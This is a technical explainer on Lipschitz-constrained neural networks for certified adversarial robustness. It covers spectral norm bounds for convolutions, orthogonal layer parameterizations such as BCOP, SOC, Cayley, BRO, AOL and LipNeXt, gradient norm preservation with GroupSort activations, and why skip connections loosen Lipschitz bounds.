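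Many convolutional layers pad with zeros, so the circular result is only an approximation for them. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) gives a method to adjust the circular singular values to this case. An upper bound is enough for a certificate. Surrounding the image with a border of zeros, applying the circular convolution and cropping the result gives the same output as zero padding. Neither the border nor the cropping can increase the length of a vector, so the norm of the circular convolution on the slightly larger image is a valid bound.

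Convolutions with a stride above 1 are harder to handle exactly. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) states that no practical algorithm is known for computing all their singular values, and uses power iteration to find the largest and smallest. The stride-1 norm is still an upper bound, because a larger stride only drops some of the outputs.

### A bound from above

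Power iteration works for any stride and padding if each round applies the actual convolution and its transpose, but its estimate is still too low until it converges. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, proposed a method that approaches the norm from the other side. It starts with G₁ = W and repeats

G_{t+1} = G_tᵀ G_t,

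using the conjugate transpose if the matrix is complex. Every step squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Undoing the repeated squaring therefore gives

‖G_t‖_F^(1/2^(t−1)) = (σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t).

The right-hand side is at least σ₁, because σ₁^(2^t) is one of the terms in the sum and the others are not negative. As t grows, that term dominates and the bound approaches σ₁. For the example matrix, the first three bounds are 1.732, 1.627 and 1.61813, and the fourth is correct to seven decimal places.

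When Delattre and colleagues computed spectral norms with both methods, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Gram iteration also gives the same answer every time, since it doesn't start from a random vector. However, it needs the matrix itself, whereas power iteration needs only the matrix's products with vectors. The full matrix of a convolution is too large for this, so Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on all n² frequency matrices in parallel and take the largest bound. They rescale the matrices at each step because repeated squaring would soon overflow, then undo the rescaling at the end so that the result remains an upper bound.

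Dividing a layer by the bound from Gram iteration guarantees a norm of at most 1, no matter how early the iteration stops. But it shrinks the smaller singular values along with the largest.

### Parseval networks and Björck's iteration

If all the singular values of W equal 1, the layer preserves the length of every vector. This also makes the layer product bound much tighter. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the norm of the product equals the product of the norms, and only the activations can make the true constant smaller than the bound. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve every length. At best it satisfies WWᵀ = I, which preserves length in some directions and sends the rest to zero.

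Cisse and colleagues pursued this idea in 2017 with Parseval networks. They added the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F

for each layer, which is zero exactly when WᵀW = I. As Brau and colleagues show, a gradient step on this penalty alone, with β and the learning rate both set to 1/2, is

W ← W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

This is the simplest version of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to W. It replaces each singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2 and doesn't change the singular vectors. Dividing the example matrix by its norm gives singular values of 1 and 0.382. The first stays at 1, and the second becomes 0.545, 0.737, 0.905, 0.987 and 0.9997 over five steps. Convergence is quadratic near 1, where each step turns an error of e into about 1.5e².

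If W starts with a norm of at most 1, its norm stays at most 1, because σ(3 − σ²)/2 never exceeds 1 for σ between 0 and 1. Stopping early can therefore leave some singular values slightly below 1, but none above it. Parseval networks lose this guarantee because the classification loss acts on the same weights as the penalty. Each training step can move W away from the orthogonal matrices, and only a few corrective steps are practical, so W ends up only approximately orthogonal. The penalty takes a few matrix products per update and adds no computation after training, but it does not guarantee that the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

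### Orthogonal convolutions by construction

Parameterization removes this conflict. Gradient descent updates an unconstrained matrix or kernel θ, and the layer applies Φ(θ), which is always orthogonal. For a dense layer, Φ can be Björck's iteration, run to convergence inside the network. Convolutions are harder because Φ(θ) must be orthogonal as an n²c × n²c matrix and should also take little compute to apply.

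BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterization) builds an orthogonal kernel out of small ones. Let P be the orthogonal projection of the c channels onto some subspace. A kernel two pixels wide with weights P and I − P splits the vector at each pixel into two perpendicular parts, leaves one in place and shifts the other by one pixel. This preserves the total length, so the convolution is orthogonal with circular padding. Combining k − 1 such horizontal kernels, k − 1 vertical ones and one orthogonal c × c matrix gives an orthogonal k × k kernel.

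BCOP therefore needs 2k − 1 matrices for a k × k kernel, or five for a 3 × 3 kernel, and runs Björck's iteration on each. The projections come from P = UUᵀ, where U holds some of the columns of one of these matrices. If the iteration stops early, the nonzero eigenvalues of P are slightly below 1, so the convolution is not quite orthogonal, but its norm is still at most 1. Constructing the kernel adds time to every weight update, but after training the layer can store the finished kernel and run as fast as an ordinary convolution.

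SOC (skew orthogonal convolution), which Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, uses the matrix exponential. For any square θ, the matrix A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Its exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

is orthogonal, because the transpose exp(−A) is also the inverse. For a convolution, θᵀ stands for the kernel with its input and output channels swapped and its window flipped in both directions. Multiplying by A then means convolving, and the layer adds up x, A ⋆ x, A ⋆ A ⋆ x / 2 and so on, where ⋆ denotes convolution.

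Each term requires one more convolution, so a layer that stops after the term of order p needs about p times as much computation as an ordinary one. During training, it also stores p intermediate images for back-propagation. Brau and colleagues note that SOC cannot store a finished kernel after training, so the extra computation remains at inference. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) nevertheless describes SOC as apparently more efficient than BCOP.

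Truncating the series also makes SOC only approximately orthogonal. If A has singular values of 1, for instance, the truncated series has singular values of 1.118 at order 2, 0.972 at order 3, 0.994 at order 4 and 1.001 at order 5. Some of these exceed 1, so a strict proof has to add the truncation error, which is at most ‖A‖^(p+1)/(p + 1)! at order p.

The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to convolutions in 2021, turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one without an infinite series:

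Cay(A) = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

For a skew-symmetric A, the vectors v and Av are perpendicular, so (I − A)v and (I + A)v have the same length. The Cayley transform therefore preserves length. Luo and colleagues point out that it can't produce orthogonal matrices with −1 as an eigenvalue. In two dimensions, it produces every rotation except a half-turn, and no reflections.

To apply the transform to a convolution, the layer orthogonalizes each c × c matrix in the frequency domain. This takes n² matrix inversions per weight update, or on the order of n²c³ operations. The resulting kernel would usually be as large as the image, so even after training, the layer converts its input to the frequency domain, multiplies it by the orthogonal matrices and converts the result back. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image, the layer must store about 4.2 million numbers for these matrices, roughly 114 times the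 number of weights in a 3 × 3 kernel.

BRO (block reflector orthogonal), which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, also works at each frequency but uses a cheaper formula. For a matrix V with c rows and r < c independent columns,

BRO(V) = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Subtracting this projection twice reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector keeps its length. V must have more rows than columns, because an invertible square V would always give −I. Every block reflector has −1 as an eigenvalue, so the Cayley transform cannot produce it. A single reflector is also a special kind of orthogonal matrix, since applying it twice gives the identity.

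BRO uses an exact formula and inverts only an r × r matrix at each frequency, but it still needs the Fourier transforms and complex arithmetic. Hu and colleagues report that the complex arithmetic prevents BRONet, a network built from BRO layers, from making full use of hardware designed for low-precision numbers.

The frequency method can also use other formulas. LOT uses θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), the matrix that Björck's iteration converges to. A later variant avoids computing the matrix square root by using a Cholesky decomposition, which factors θᵀθ into a triangular matrix and its transpose.

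### Rescaling the columns

AOL (almost-orthogonal Lipschitz) layers, which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, give up exact orthogonality for a simpler computation. They multiply each column of θ by its own factor:

AOL(θ) = θ D^(−1/2), where Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ| and D is diagonal.

The entries of θᵀθ are the inner products of the columns, so a column that overlaps with many others shrinks more. To prove that the result is 1-Lipschitz, take any vector v. Since |vᵢvⱼ| is at most (vᵢ² + vⱼ²)/2,

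‖θv‖² = Σᵢⱼ (θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ| (vᵢ² + vⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ Dᵢᵢvᵢ² = ‖D^(1/2)v‖².

Setting v = D^(−1/2)w gives ‖AOL(θ)w‖ ≤ ‖w‖ for every w.

If the columns are already perpendicular, D contains just their squared lengths, and the result has perpendicular unit columns. Otherwise, some singular values fall below 1. The example matrix ends up with 1 and 0.408, hardly better than the 1 and 0.382 from spectral normalization. Even the largest singular value can be below 1. For example, three unit columns in a plane, at 120° to one another, end up with singular values of 0.87. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee the near-orthogonality that AOL is named for, but Hu and colleagues note that experiments find AOL layers nearly orthogonal by the end of Lipschitz-based training.

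For a convolution, D is computed by convolving the kernel with its own transpose and summing the absolute values of the result. This takes one small computation per update, regardless of image size. The layer needs no iteration, inversion or Fourier transform, and the rescaled kernel can be stored after training.

### Letting the optimizer keep the constraint

All of these parameterizations compute Φ(θ) and differentiate through it at every training update. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues scaled to billions of parameters, removes Φ. Its weight matrices start orthogonal, and the optimizer keeps them orthogonal.

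An ordinary step X − η∇f(X), where f is the loss and η the learning rate, would leave this set. The optimizer instead takes the part of the gradient that points along the set, which amounts to keeping the skew-symmetric part of Xᵀ∇f(X), and updates by multiplication:

X ← X exp(−ηS), where S = ½(Xᵀ∇f(X) − ∇f(X)ᵀX).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is its product with X. Hu and colleagues' version has an extra factor of 1/2, which only changes the learning rate. They combine this update with Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales the step using averages of past gradients. Their pseudocode omits the skew-symmetric step in their equation, and without that step the update would not preserve orthogonality.

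SOC uses the same exponential, but its exponent A must encode the whole layer and can be large. In LipNeXt, the exponent is only one small update, so a few terms of the series are accurate enough. The optimizer stops at the quadratic term if the Frobenius norm of the exponent is below 0.05, uses one or two more terms for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential for larger norms. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

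The quadratic approximation's small errors accumulate. At the 0.05 limit, it can increase a singular value by about two parts in ten million per step, or 0.02% over a thousand steps in the same direction. To correct this, the optimizer uses a singular value decomposition to replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). It also periodically returns to an earlier X and applies only half of the accumulated updates, which stabilizes training. Removing either technique lowered CRA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

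The method works for matrices but not for convolution kernels. According to Brau and colleagues, no known update acts directly on a k × k kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring pixels with fixed shifts. Each block computes

Rᵀ S(RX),

where X is now the image with its channels, R is an orthogonal matrix that acts on the channels at each pixel, and S moves some of the resulting channels by one pixel up, down, left or right, wrapping around at the edges. Shifting only rearranges the numbers, so the whole operation preserves length. A second orthogonal matrix and a 1-Lipschitz activation follow.

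Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions with circular padding. When the kernel is small compared with the image, such a convolution preserves length only if the kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. To preserve length, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. But if it has two or more nonzero weights, some shift makes only the first and last of them overlap, so the dot product is the product of those two weights, which is not zero.

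With several channels, many more orthogonal convolutions are possible, as BCOP shows. LipNeXt's operation is one of them, although the paper calls the design convolution-free. Multiplying out RᵀSR gives a cross-shaped 3 × 3 kernel whose five weights are projections that add up to the identity, the same structure as BCOP's pair P and I − P. Unlike BCOP, LipNeXt fixes how many channels move in each direction and learns only R, which the optimizer can keep orthogonal.

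The standard setting shifts a quarter of the channels, one sixteenth in each direction. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2% with no shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel destroys information about position. Circular padding also hides where the edges are, so they add a learned position signal to the input of each block.

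On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt model with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. The networks differ in more than their constraints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect on training time. LipNeXt uses only real-valued matrix products and shifts, and trains stably with 16-bit numbers.

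The table compares the methods as they apply to image layers, ignoring rounding errors. The frequency-based entries assume circular padding and stride 1.

| Method | Norm at most 1? | Singular values | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization, power iteration | Approximately; not for the convolution if it uses the reshaped kernel | Largest near 1, others shrink in proportion | One product with W and one with Wᵀ per update |
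| Division by a Gram bound | Yes | Largest at or just below 1, others shrink in proportion | A few c × c products per frequency |
| Clipping | Not after cutting the kernel back to k × k | Only values above the limit change | n² singular value decompositions each time |
| Parseval penalty | No | Near 1 | A few matrix products per update |
| BCOP | Yes | 1, or slightly less if Björck's iteration stops early | Björck's iteration on 2k − 1 matrices per update; none after training |
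| SOC | Up to the truncation error | Near 1 | One convolution per term, also after training |
| Cayley | Yes | All 1 | A c × c inverse per frequency; Fourier transforms also after training |
| BRO | Yes | All 1 | An r × r inverse per frequency; Fourier transforms also after training |
| AOL | Yes | At most 1, often near 1 after training | One small kernel computation per update; none after training |
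| LipNeXt | Yes, after each epoch's correction | All 1 | Up to five matrix products per update and one decomposition per epoch |

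## What do Lipschitz constraints do to gradients?

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly after each batch of examples to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are. Back-propagation computes these changes by carrying the gradient back from the scores through the layers. Limiting how much each layer can stretch its input also limits how much the gradient can grow on the way back, but it does not stop the gradient from shrinking.

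### Growth and decay with depth

Write the network as F = f_K ∘ ⋯ ∘ f₁, and let J_k be the Jacobian of layer k at the values it receives. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the input is

∇ₓℓ = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J_Kᵀ g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Back-propagation evaluates this product from right to left, one transposed Jacobian at a time. A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so layer k multiplies the gradient's length by at most ‖J_k‖, which is at most Lip(f_k).

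If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the gradient never becomes longer than g. Without that limit, a gradient that grew by a factor of 1.1 per layer would be 117 times longer after 50 layers. But the constraint sets no lower bound on the gradient's length. A factor of 0.9 per layer leaves 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 of the length after 20 layers and 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 after 50. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) call this gradient norm attenuation in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*.

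A layer avoids shrinking gradients if ‖J_kᵀv‖ = ‖v‖ for every vector v. This property is called gradient norm preservation, and a chain of layers has it if each layer does. A layer with more outputs than inputs cannot have it, because its transposed Jacobian maps a larger space into a smaller one and must send some nonzero vectors to zero. Li and colleagues' classifiers mostly narrow from layer to layer, so usually only the first layer had more outputs than inputs.

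Gradient decay also weakens certificates when the proved Lipschitz bound doesn't account for it. This happens when layers have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 but shrink most of the gradients that reach them, so the proved bound stays at 1 while the network is much flatter near the data. Brau and colleagues explain that in a two-class network with a single score, a score whose gradient is shorter than 1 grows more slowly than the distance to the decision boundary. For example, if the slope is 0.12 all the way to the boundary, an input at distance 0.5 has a score of 0.06, and with L = 1 its certified radius is also 0.06. Uniform, known decay would do no harm. If each of 20 layers had a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, the layer product bound would be 0.12, and dividing the margin by 0.12 would make up for the flatter scores.

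### Gradients for inputs and gradients for weights

Robustness depends on how the scores change with the input, and training depends on how the loss changes with the weights. The two are related, because back-propagation uses the same Jacobians for both. Suppose a linear layer computes z = Wh + b, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Then

∇_W ℓ = δhᵀ, with Frobenius norm ‖δ‖ ‖h‖.

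If every later layer is 1-Lipschitz, ‖δ‖ is at most ‖g‖, so the weight gradient is at most ‖g‖ ‖h‖.

This bound requires a limit on the later layers' Lipschitz constant, not just the whole network's. The network F(x) = w₂w₁x with w₁ = 0.001 and w₂ = 1,000 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its derivative with respect to w₁ is 1,000x. The loss must also have a bounded gradient with respect to the scores. Cross-entropy does, since its gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0s elsewhere, and its length is at most √2. ‖h‖ must be bounded too, which requires bounded inputs and biases, because a 1-Lipschitz layer with a huge bias can still output a huge vector.

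When a layer computes W = Φ(θ) from unconstrained weights θ, the gradient also passes through Φ. With spectral normalization, for instance, doubling θ leaves W unchanged but halves the gradient with respect to θ. Even when all these conditions hold, the weight gradient is bounded only from above. It may be close to zero, and then the layer hardly learns. Whether a given step lowers the loss depends instead on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

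### A ReLU network that keeps the gradient is linear

Orthogonal layers preserve the gradient's length, but ReLU does not. It has slope 0 where a neuron's input is negative, so back-propagation sets those entries of the gradient to zero. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proved that this loss of gradient length limits which functions a constrained network can represent.

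One theorem covers networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and elementwise activations with slopes between 0 and 1. If the gradient of such a network with respect to its input has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

To see why, let w be the last weight matrix, which is a single row, let dᵢ be the slopes of the activations just before it, and let J be the Jacobian of everything earlier. The gradient is w diag(d) J, so

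1 = ‖w diag(d) J‖ ≤ ‖w diag(d)‖ ‖J‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ‖J‖ ≤ 1.

All of these quantities must be equal, which gives ‖w diag(d)‖ = ‖w‖, or

Σᵢ (1 − dᵢ²) wᵢ² = 0.

No term in the sum is negative, so every neuron with a nonzero weight wᵢ has slope 1 at almost every input. A ReLU neuron with this slope is always on and passes its input through unchanged. The last two linear layers therefore merge into one, and repeating the argument for the earlier activations reduces the whole network to a single linear layer.

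The absolute value |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, but it is not linear, so no such network can equal it. The usual ReLU construction is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, 1), each with spectral norm √2. Dividing both by √2 satisfies the constraint but changes the output to |x|/2. At any x, one of the two neurons is off, which halves the slope. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, deeper ReLU networks approximated such functions better, but the difficulty remained.

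A classifier doesn't need slope 1 everywhere, so Anil and colleagues also tested classification on MNIST. They trained ReLU networks with orthogonal weights, scaled so that the Lipschitz constant was at most 10, and found that the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training images reached only about 8. Tight limits also kept neurons on for more of the images. Without the constraint, almost no neuron was on for more than 40% of them, but under tight limits about 10% of neurons, in the worst case, never switched off and so did no nonlinear processing. Anil and colleagues could not tell how much capacity the networks lost as a result.

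### Sorting instead of discarding

Their remedy is an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax and puts the larger value of each pair first. ReLU maps (−2, 3) to (0, 3), losing the −2, while MaxMin maps it to (3, −2). The Jacobian of a sort is a permutation matrix, which only rearranges the entries of a vector, so GroupSort preserves the gradient's length. GroupSort is still nonlinear because the permutation depends on the values.

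MaxMin can represent the absolute value exactly. Multiplying x by the column (1/√2, −1/√2) and applying MaxMin gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Multiplying this by the row (1/√2, −1/√2) gives |x|, and both matrices have norm 1.

Householder activations generalize the swap in MaxMin to a learnable reflection. For a unit vector v, the activation leaves z unchanged if vᵀz > 0 and otherwise returns its mirror image, z − 2v(vᵀz). The two cases agree where vᵀz = 0, so the function is continuous, and its Jacobian is orthogonal in both cases. Setting v = (1/√2, −1/√2) gives MaxMin.

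To compare activations, Anil and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. It also equals the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages under the two distributions. They chose distributions with a distance of exactly 1, for which the maximizing function is a cone with slope 1 almost everywhere, and trained constrained networks to maximize the difference. A network can reach a difference of 1 only if it can represent the cone.

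With 128 input dimensions and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51 and MaxMin networks scored 0.87. With seven layers, the scores rose to 0.60 and 0.95. With 512 dimensions and seven layers, they were 0.49 and 0.88. Networks that sort the whole layer scored 1.00 in every setting, although Anil and colleagues found that these networks are often harder to train than MaxMin networks.

This test favours gradient norm preservation by design, since the optimal function has slope 1. But a perfect two-class certificate has the same requirement, because the distance to the decision boundary also has slope 1 almost everywhere. ReLU is at a disadvantage only under a norm constraint. In *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020), unconstrained ReLU networks, whose Lipschitz constants were above 1, fitted noiseless data slightly better than GroupSort networks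 did.

### Experiments with orthogonal convolutions

Li and colleagues extended these ideas to image networks with an orthogonal convolution called BCOP. They compared it with spectral normalization of the full convolution and with a method that orthogonalizes the reshaped kernel, then scales it down to guarantee a norm of at most 1. One task was to estimate the Wasserstein distance between STL-10 photographs and images from a trained generator. Every estimate is a lower bound on the true distance, so a higher estimate means a better network.

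| Convolution | With ReLU | With MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 7.06 | 7.39 |
| Orthogonalized reshaped kernel | 7.82 | 8.95 |
| BCOP | 8.28 | 9.91 |

Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised the estimate by 1.63 with BCOP but by only 0.33 with spectral normalization, which is less than the variation between runs. Preserving the gradient in the activations seems to help little if the linear layers lose it. Anil and colleagues had found a similar pattern in fully connected networks on MNIST. Their estimates were 0.95 with ReLU and spectral normalization, 1.36 with only the activation changed, 1.40 with only the weights changed to orthogonal ones, and 2.16 with both changed.

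BCOP also outperformed spectral normalization in certified classification. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, Li and colleagues' larger network reached 72.2% accuracy and 58.3% CRA with BCOP, compared with 67.5% and 53.6% with spectral normalization. The strongest attack they ran on the whole test set reduced the BCOP network's accuracy to 64.1%, so its true robust accuracy lies between 58.3% and 64.1%.

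Li and colleagues also looked at the singular values of one convolution in each network. Training with spectral normalization or the reshaped kernel had pushed many of them to zero, while all of BCOP's stayed at 1. They illustrate one possible cause with the problem of maximizing 2a + b over matrices diag(a, b) with spectral norm at most 1. The maximum is at a = b = 1. A gradient step adds twice as much to a as to b, and dividing by the larger entry then brings a back to 1 but also shrinks b. Repeating these two steps leads to a = 1 and b = 0.5, where the steps cancel each other.

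That trap exists only if the division comes after each gradient step. If the network instead divides by the norm in its forward pass and back-propagates through the division, the objective becomes 2 + b/a for a > b, and gradient ascent raises b until it equals a. Li and colleagues used this version in their experiments because it performed better. Many singular values still fell to zero, so the trap cannot fully explain why they do.

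Orthogonality creates a different problem for gradient descent because the set of orthogonal convolutions consists of disconnected pieces, and small steps cannot cross between them. Li and colleagues proved that one-dimensional orthogonal convolutions with n channels and a kernel of width k form 2(k − 1)n + 2 pieces, which is 258 for 64 channels and a kernel of width 3. They also showed that doubling the channels lets a single piece represent every convolution that their construction can produce with the original number of channels, but this quadruples the number of weights.

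To preserve gradients throughout the network, Li and colleagues also dropped skip connections and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs and can increase distances. A skip connection adds a branch g(x) to its input x. If g is 1-Lipschitz, halving the sum makes it 1-Lipschitz too. But the halved block's Jacobian maps a vector v to (v + J_g v)/2, where J_g is the Jacobian of g, and this has the same length as v only if J_g v = v. A halved block that preserves every length can therefore only add a constant to its input.

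### Decay before training starts

A network's gradients can vanish before training begins. In *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025) analysed deep feed-forward ReLU networks with AOL layers, which rescale each column of a weight matrix according to its overlap with the other columns. They assumed that the weights start as independent random numbers, as is usual, and calculated how the variance of the signal changes from layer to layer.

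In ordinary networks, one chooses the variance of the starting weights so that the signal keeps its size. This doesn't work for AOL, because multiplying all the weights by a constant has no effect after the rescaling. With zero biases, a wide layer with n inputs and d outputs multiplies the variance by about

r = n / (2(d + (n − 1)√(2d/π))),

whatever the starting variance. The 2 in front comes from ReLU, which removes half of the signal on average. The term with the square root comes from the overlaps. Two random columns overlap only slightly, but in a layer of width 2,048 the 2,047 overlaps of one column add up to about 36 times its squared length, and AOL shrinks the column accordingly.

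For that width, r is about 0.013, so each layer shrinks the signal to about 12% of its typical size. After ten layers, less than a billionth remains. Juston and colleagues found that the variance shrinks whatever the layer's dimensions, and that the gradient decays by the same kind of factor in the backward pass. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization* (2026) describes this decay as faster than linear in depth, and by this formula it is exponential.

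Juston and colleagues showed in simulations that random biases can restore the output's variance to 1. But with r = 0.013, almost 99% of the last layer's variance comes from its own biases, which are the same for every input, so two different images still produce nearly identical outputs. The biases also don't restore the gradient, because they disappear under differentiation. Juston and colleagues conclude that no change to the initialization can correct the backward decay.

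That conclusion is too broad because it depends on the weights starting out independent. If a square weight matrix starts orthogonal, its columns don't overlap, so AOL leaves it orthogonal. ReLU alone would still cut the gradient to about 0.001 of its length over 20 layers, but MaxMin would preserve its length. The analysis also leaves out residual networks, and Meunier and colleagues had already trained 1-Lipschitz residual networks with 1,000 layers.

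### Do stable gradients make a network robust?

Whether small, steady gradients make a network robust depends on which gradients are small and where. Steady weight gradients help a network train, but ordinary networks, such as the 56-layer residual network described earlier, train well without any useful Lipschitz bound.

A small gradient of the loss with respect to the input is also weak evidence of robustness, because it may only reflect confidence. With two classes and cross-entropy, if the correct class's score leads by m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its derivative with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.047 for m = 3. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the lead to 30 and makes it ten times as steep, but the gradient of the loss shrinks by a factor of about 50 billion. The network is no more robust than before, but an attack that follows the gradient of the loss may now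 fail, which would make the network look robust.

Measuring the gradient of the scores avoids this problem, but like any sampled estimate of a Lipschitz constant, it can miss steep places between the test points. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 − 1000 ReLU(x − 0.01), where x is a single number. At x = 0 the lead is 1 and its slope is zero, but the lead falls to zero by x = 0.011.

A network with a proved Lipschitz bound still needs large margins to be certifiably robust. As a check on BCOP, Li and colleagues froze the convolutions at their random starting values and trained only the fully connected layers, which were also orthogonal. On MNIST, the larger of their two networks still classified 69.1% of test images correctly, but its CRA was zero at a radius of 1.58, which requires a margin of about 2.23. The same network with trained convolutions had a CRA of 56.4% at that radius. Both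 versions satisfied the same Lipschitz bound and used gradient-preserving layers, so those properties cannot account for the difference.

A large Lipschitz constant can also be harmless if the margins grow with it. For robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations on MNIST, Anil and colleagues allowed a constant of 1,000 in that norm and trained for a margin of 100 or 300. Li and colleagues used the same type of loss on CIFAR-10 with a constant of 1 and a target margin of 0.707, about three and a half times what a certificate at 36/255 requires.

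## Why does a skip connection make the bound loose?

Li and colleagues left skip connections out of their certified networks, but very deep networks trained without certificates usually rely on them. The usual way to bound a residual block, r(x) = x + g(x), is to add the Lipschitz constants of the skip connection and the branch g.

### Adding up the two paths

Take two inputs that differ by Δ, and let Γ be the difference between the branch's outputs for them. The block's outputs then differ by Δ + Γ, and the triangle inequality gives

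‖Δ + Γ‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ + ‖Γ‖ ≤ (1 + Lip(g)) ‖Δ‖.

So Lip(r) ≤ 1 + Lip(g). *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) derived this bound by treating the skip connection as a second function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Luo and colleagues still give it as the bound for a residual block in their 2026 review.

If every layer of the branch is 1-Lipschitz, the branch's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, but the bound for the block is still 2. *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (2020) points out that the bound therefore doubles with each skip connection. After 12 blocks it is 2¹² = 4,096. A certificate at the usual radius of 36/255 would then need a margin of about 818, compared with 0.2 for a 1-Lipschitz network.

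4,096 is also the number of routes through the network, because each route can either go through or skip each of the 12 blocks. Luo and colleagues prove a bound for networks with any pattern of skip connections by multiplying the constants along each route from input to output and adding the products. They call this sum loose because the number of routes multiplies, and they prefer to bound each block separately and multiply the block bounds. For a chain of residual blocks, however, the two calculations give the same number, since expanding (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂)⋯ produces one term per route. A perturbation can grow by the full factor of 4,096 only if the changes arriving along all the routes point in the same direction.

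### The angle between the two changes

The squared length of the block's output change is

‖Δ + Γ‖² = ‖Δ‖² + 2ΔᵀΓ + ‖Γ‖².

For a nonzero Γ, ‖Δ + Γ‖² equals (‖Δ‖ + ‖Γ‖)² only when Γ points the same way as Δ. The bound 1 + Lip(g) is therefore exact only if, for some pair of inputs, the branch stretches Δ by its full Lipschitz constant and keeps its direction, or if some pairs come arbitrarily close to this. If Γ is as long as Δ, the block stretches Δ by a factor of 2 when the angle between them is 0°, 1.41 at 90°, 1 at 120°, and 0 at 180°, where the two changes cancel.

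The Lipschitz constant of a residual block depends on the direction the block stretches most. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that the bound is unlikely to be tight, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, but this reasoning covers only typical directions. Suppose the branch multiplies its input by a random orthogonal matrix Q with several hundred rows. For a typical input change Δ, QΔ is almost perpendicular to Δ, so the block stretches Δ by a factor of about 1.41. But the eigenvalues of Q lie almost evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane, so at least one is very close to 1. Q therefore turns some directions by only a tiny angle, and the norm of I + Q is almost exactly 2.

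Randomness matters more when several blocks are stacked, because each block stretches a different direction most. With 12 independent random blocks of this kind, a typical change grows by a factor of about 64 (√2 to the twelfth power). The worst change grows by more, but the factor could reach 4,096 only if the directions that the 12 blocks stretch most all lined up. The same misalignment makes the layer product bound loose in plain networks.

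### A branch that opposes its input

A trained branch isn't random, and it may work against the skip connection. The simplest example has a single input:

r(x) = x − 2 ReLU(x).

Take the residual block r(x) = x + g(x) with g(x) = −2 max(x, 0). For positive x, r(x) = x − 2x = −x, and for negative x, r(x) = x, so r(x) = −|x|. The branch g has a slope of −2 for positive x, so Lip(g) = 2 and the triangle inequality gives a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, while the true constant is 1. Composing twelve copies of the block still gives −|x|, but the bound grows to 3¹² = 531,441.

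Li and colleagues wrote that x + g(x) can be guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz only if g is constant. This is true if the guarantee comes from the triangle inequality, but not in general. For example, g(x) = −2 max(x, 0) is not constant, yet x + g(x) = −|x| is 1-Lipschitz.

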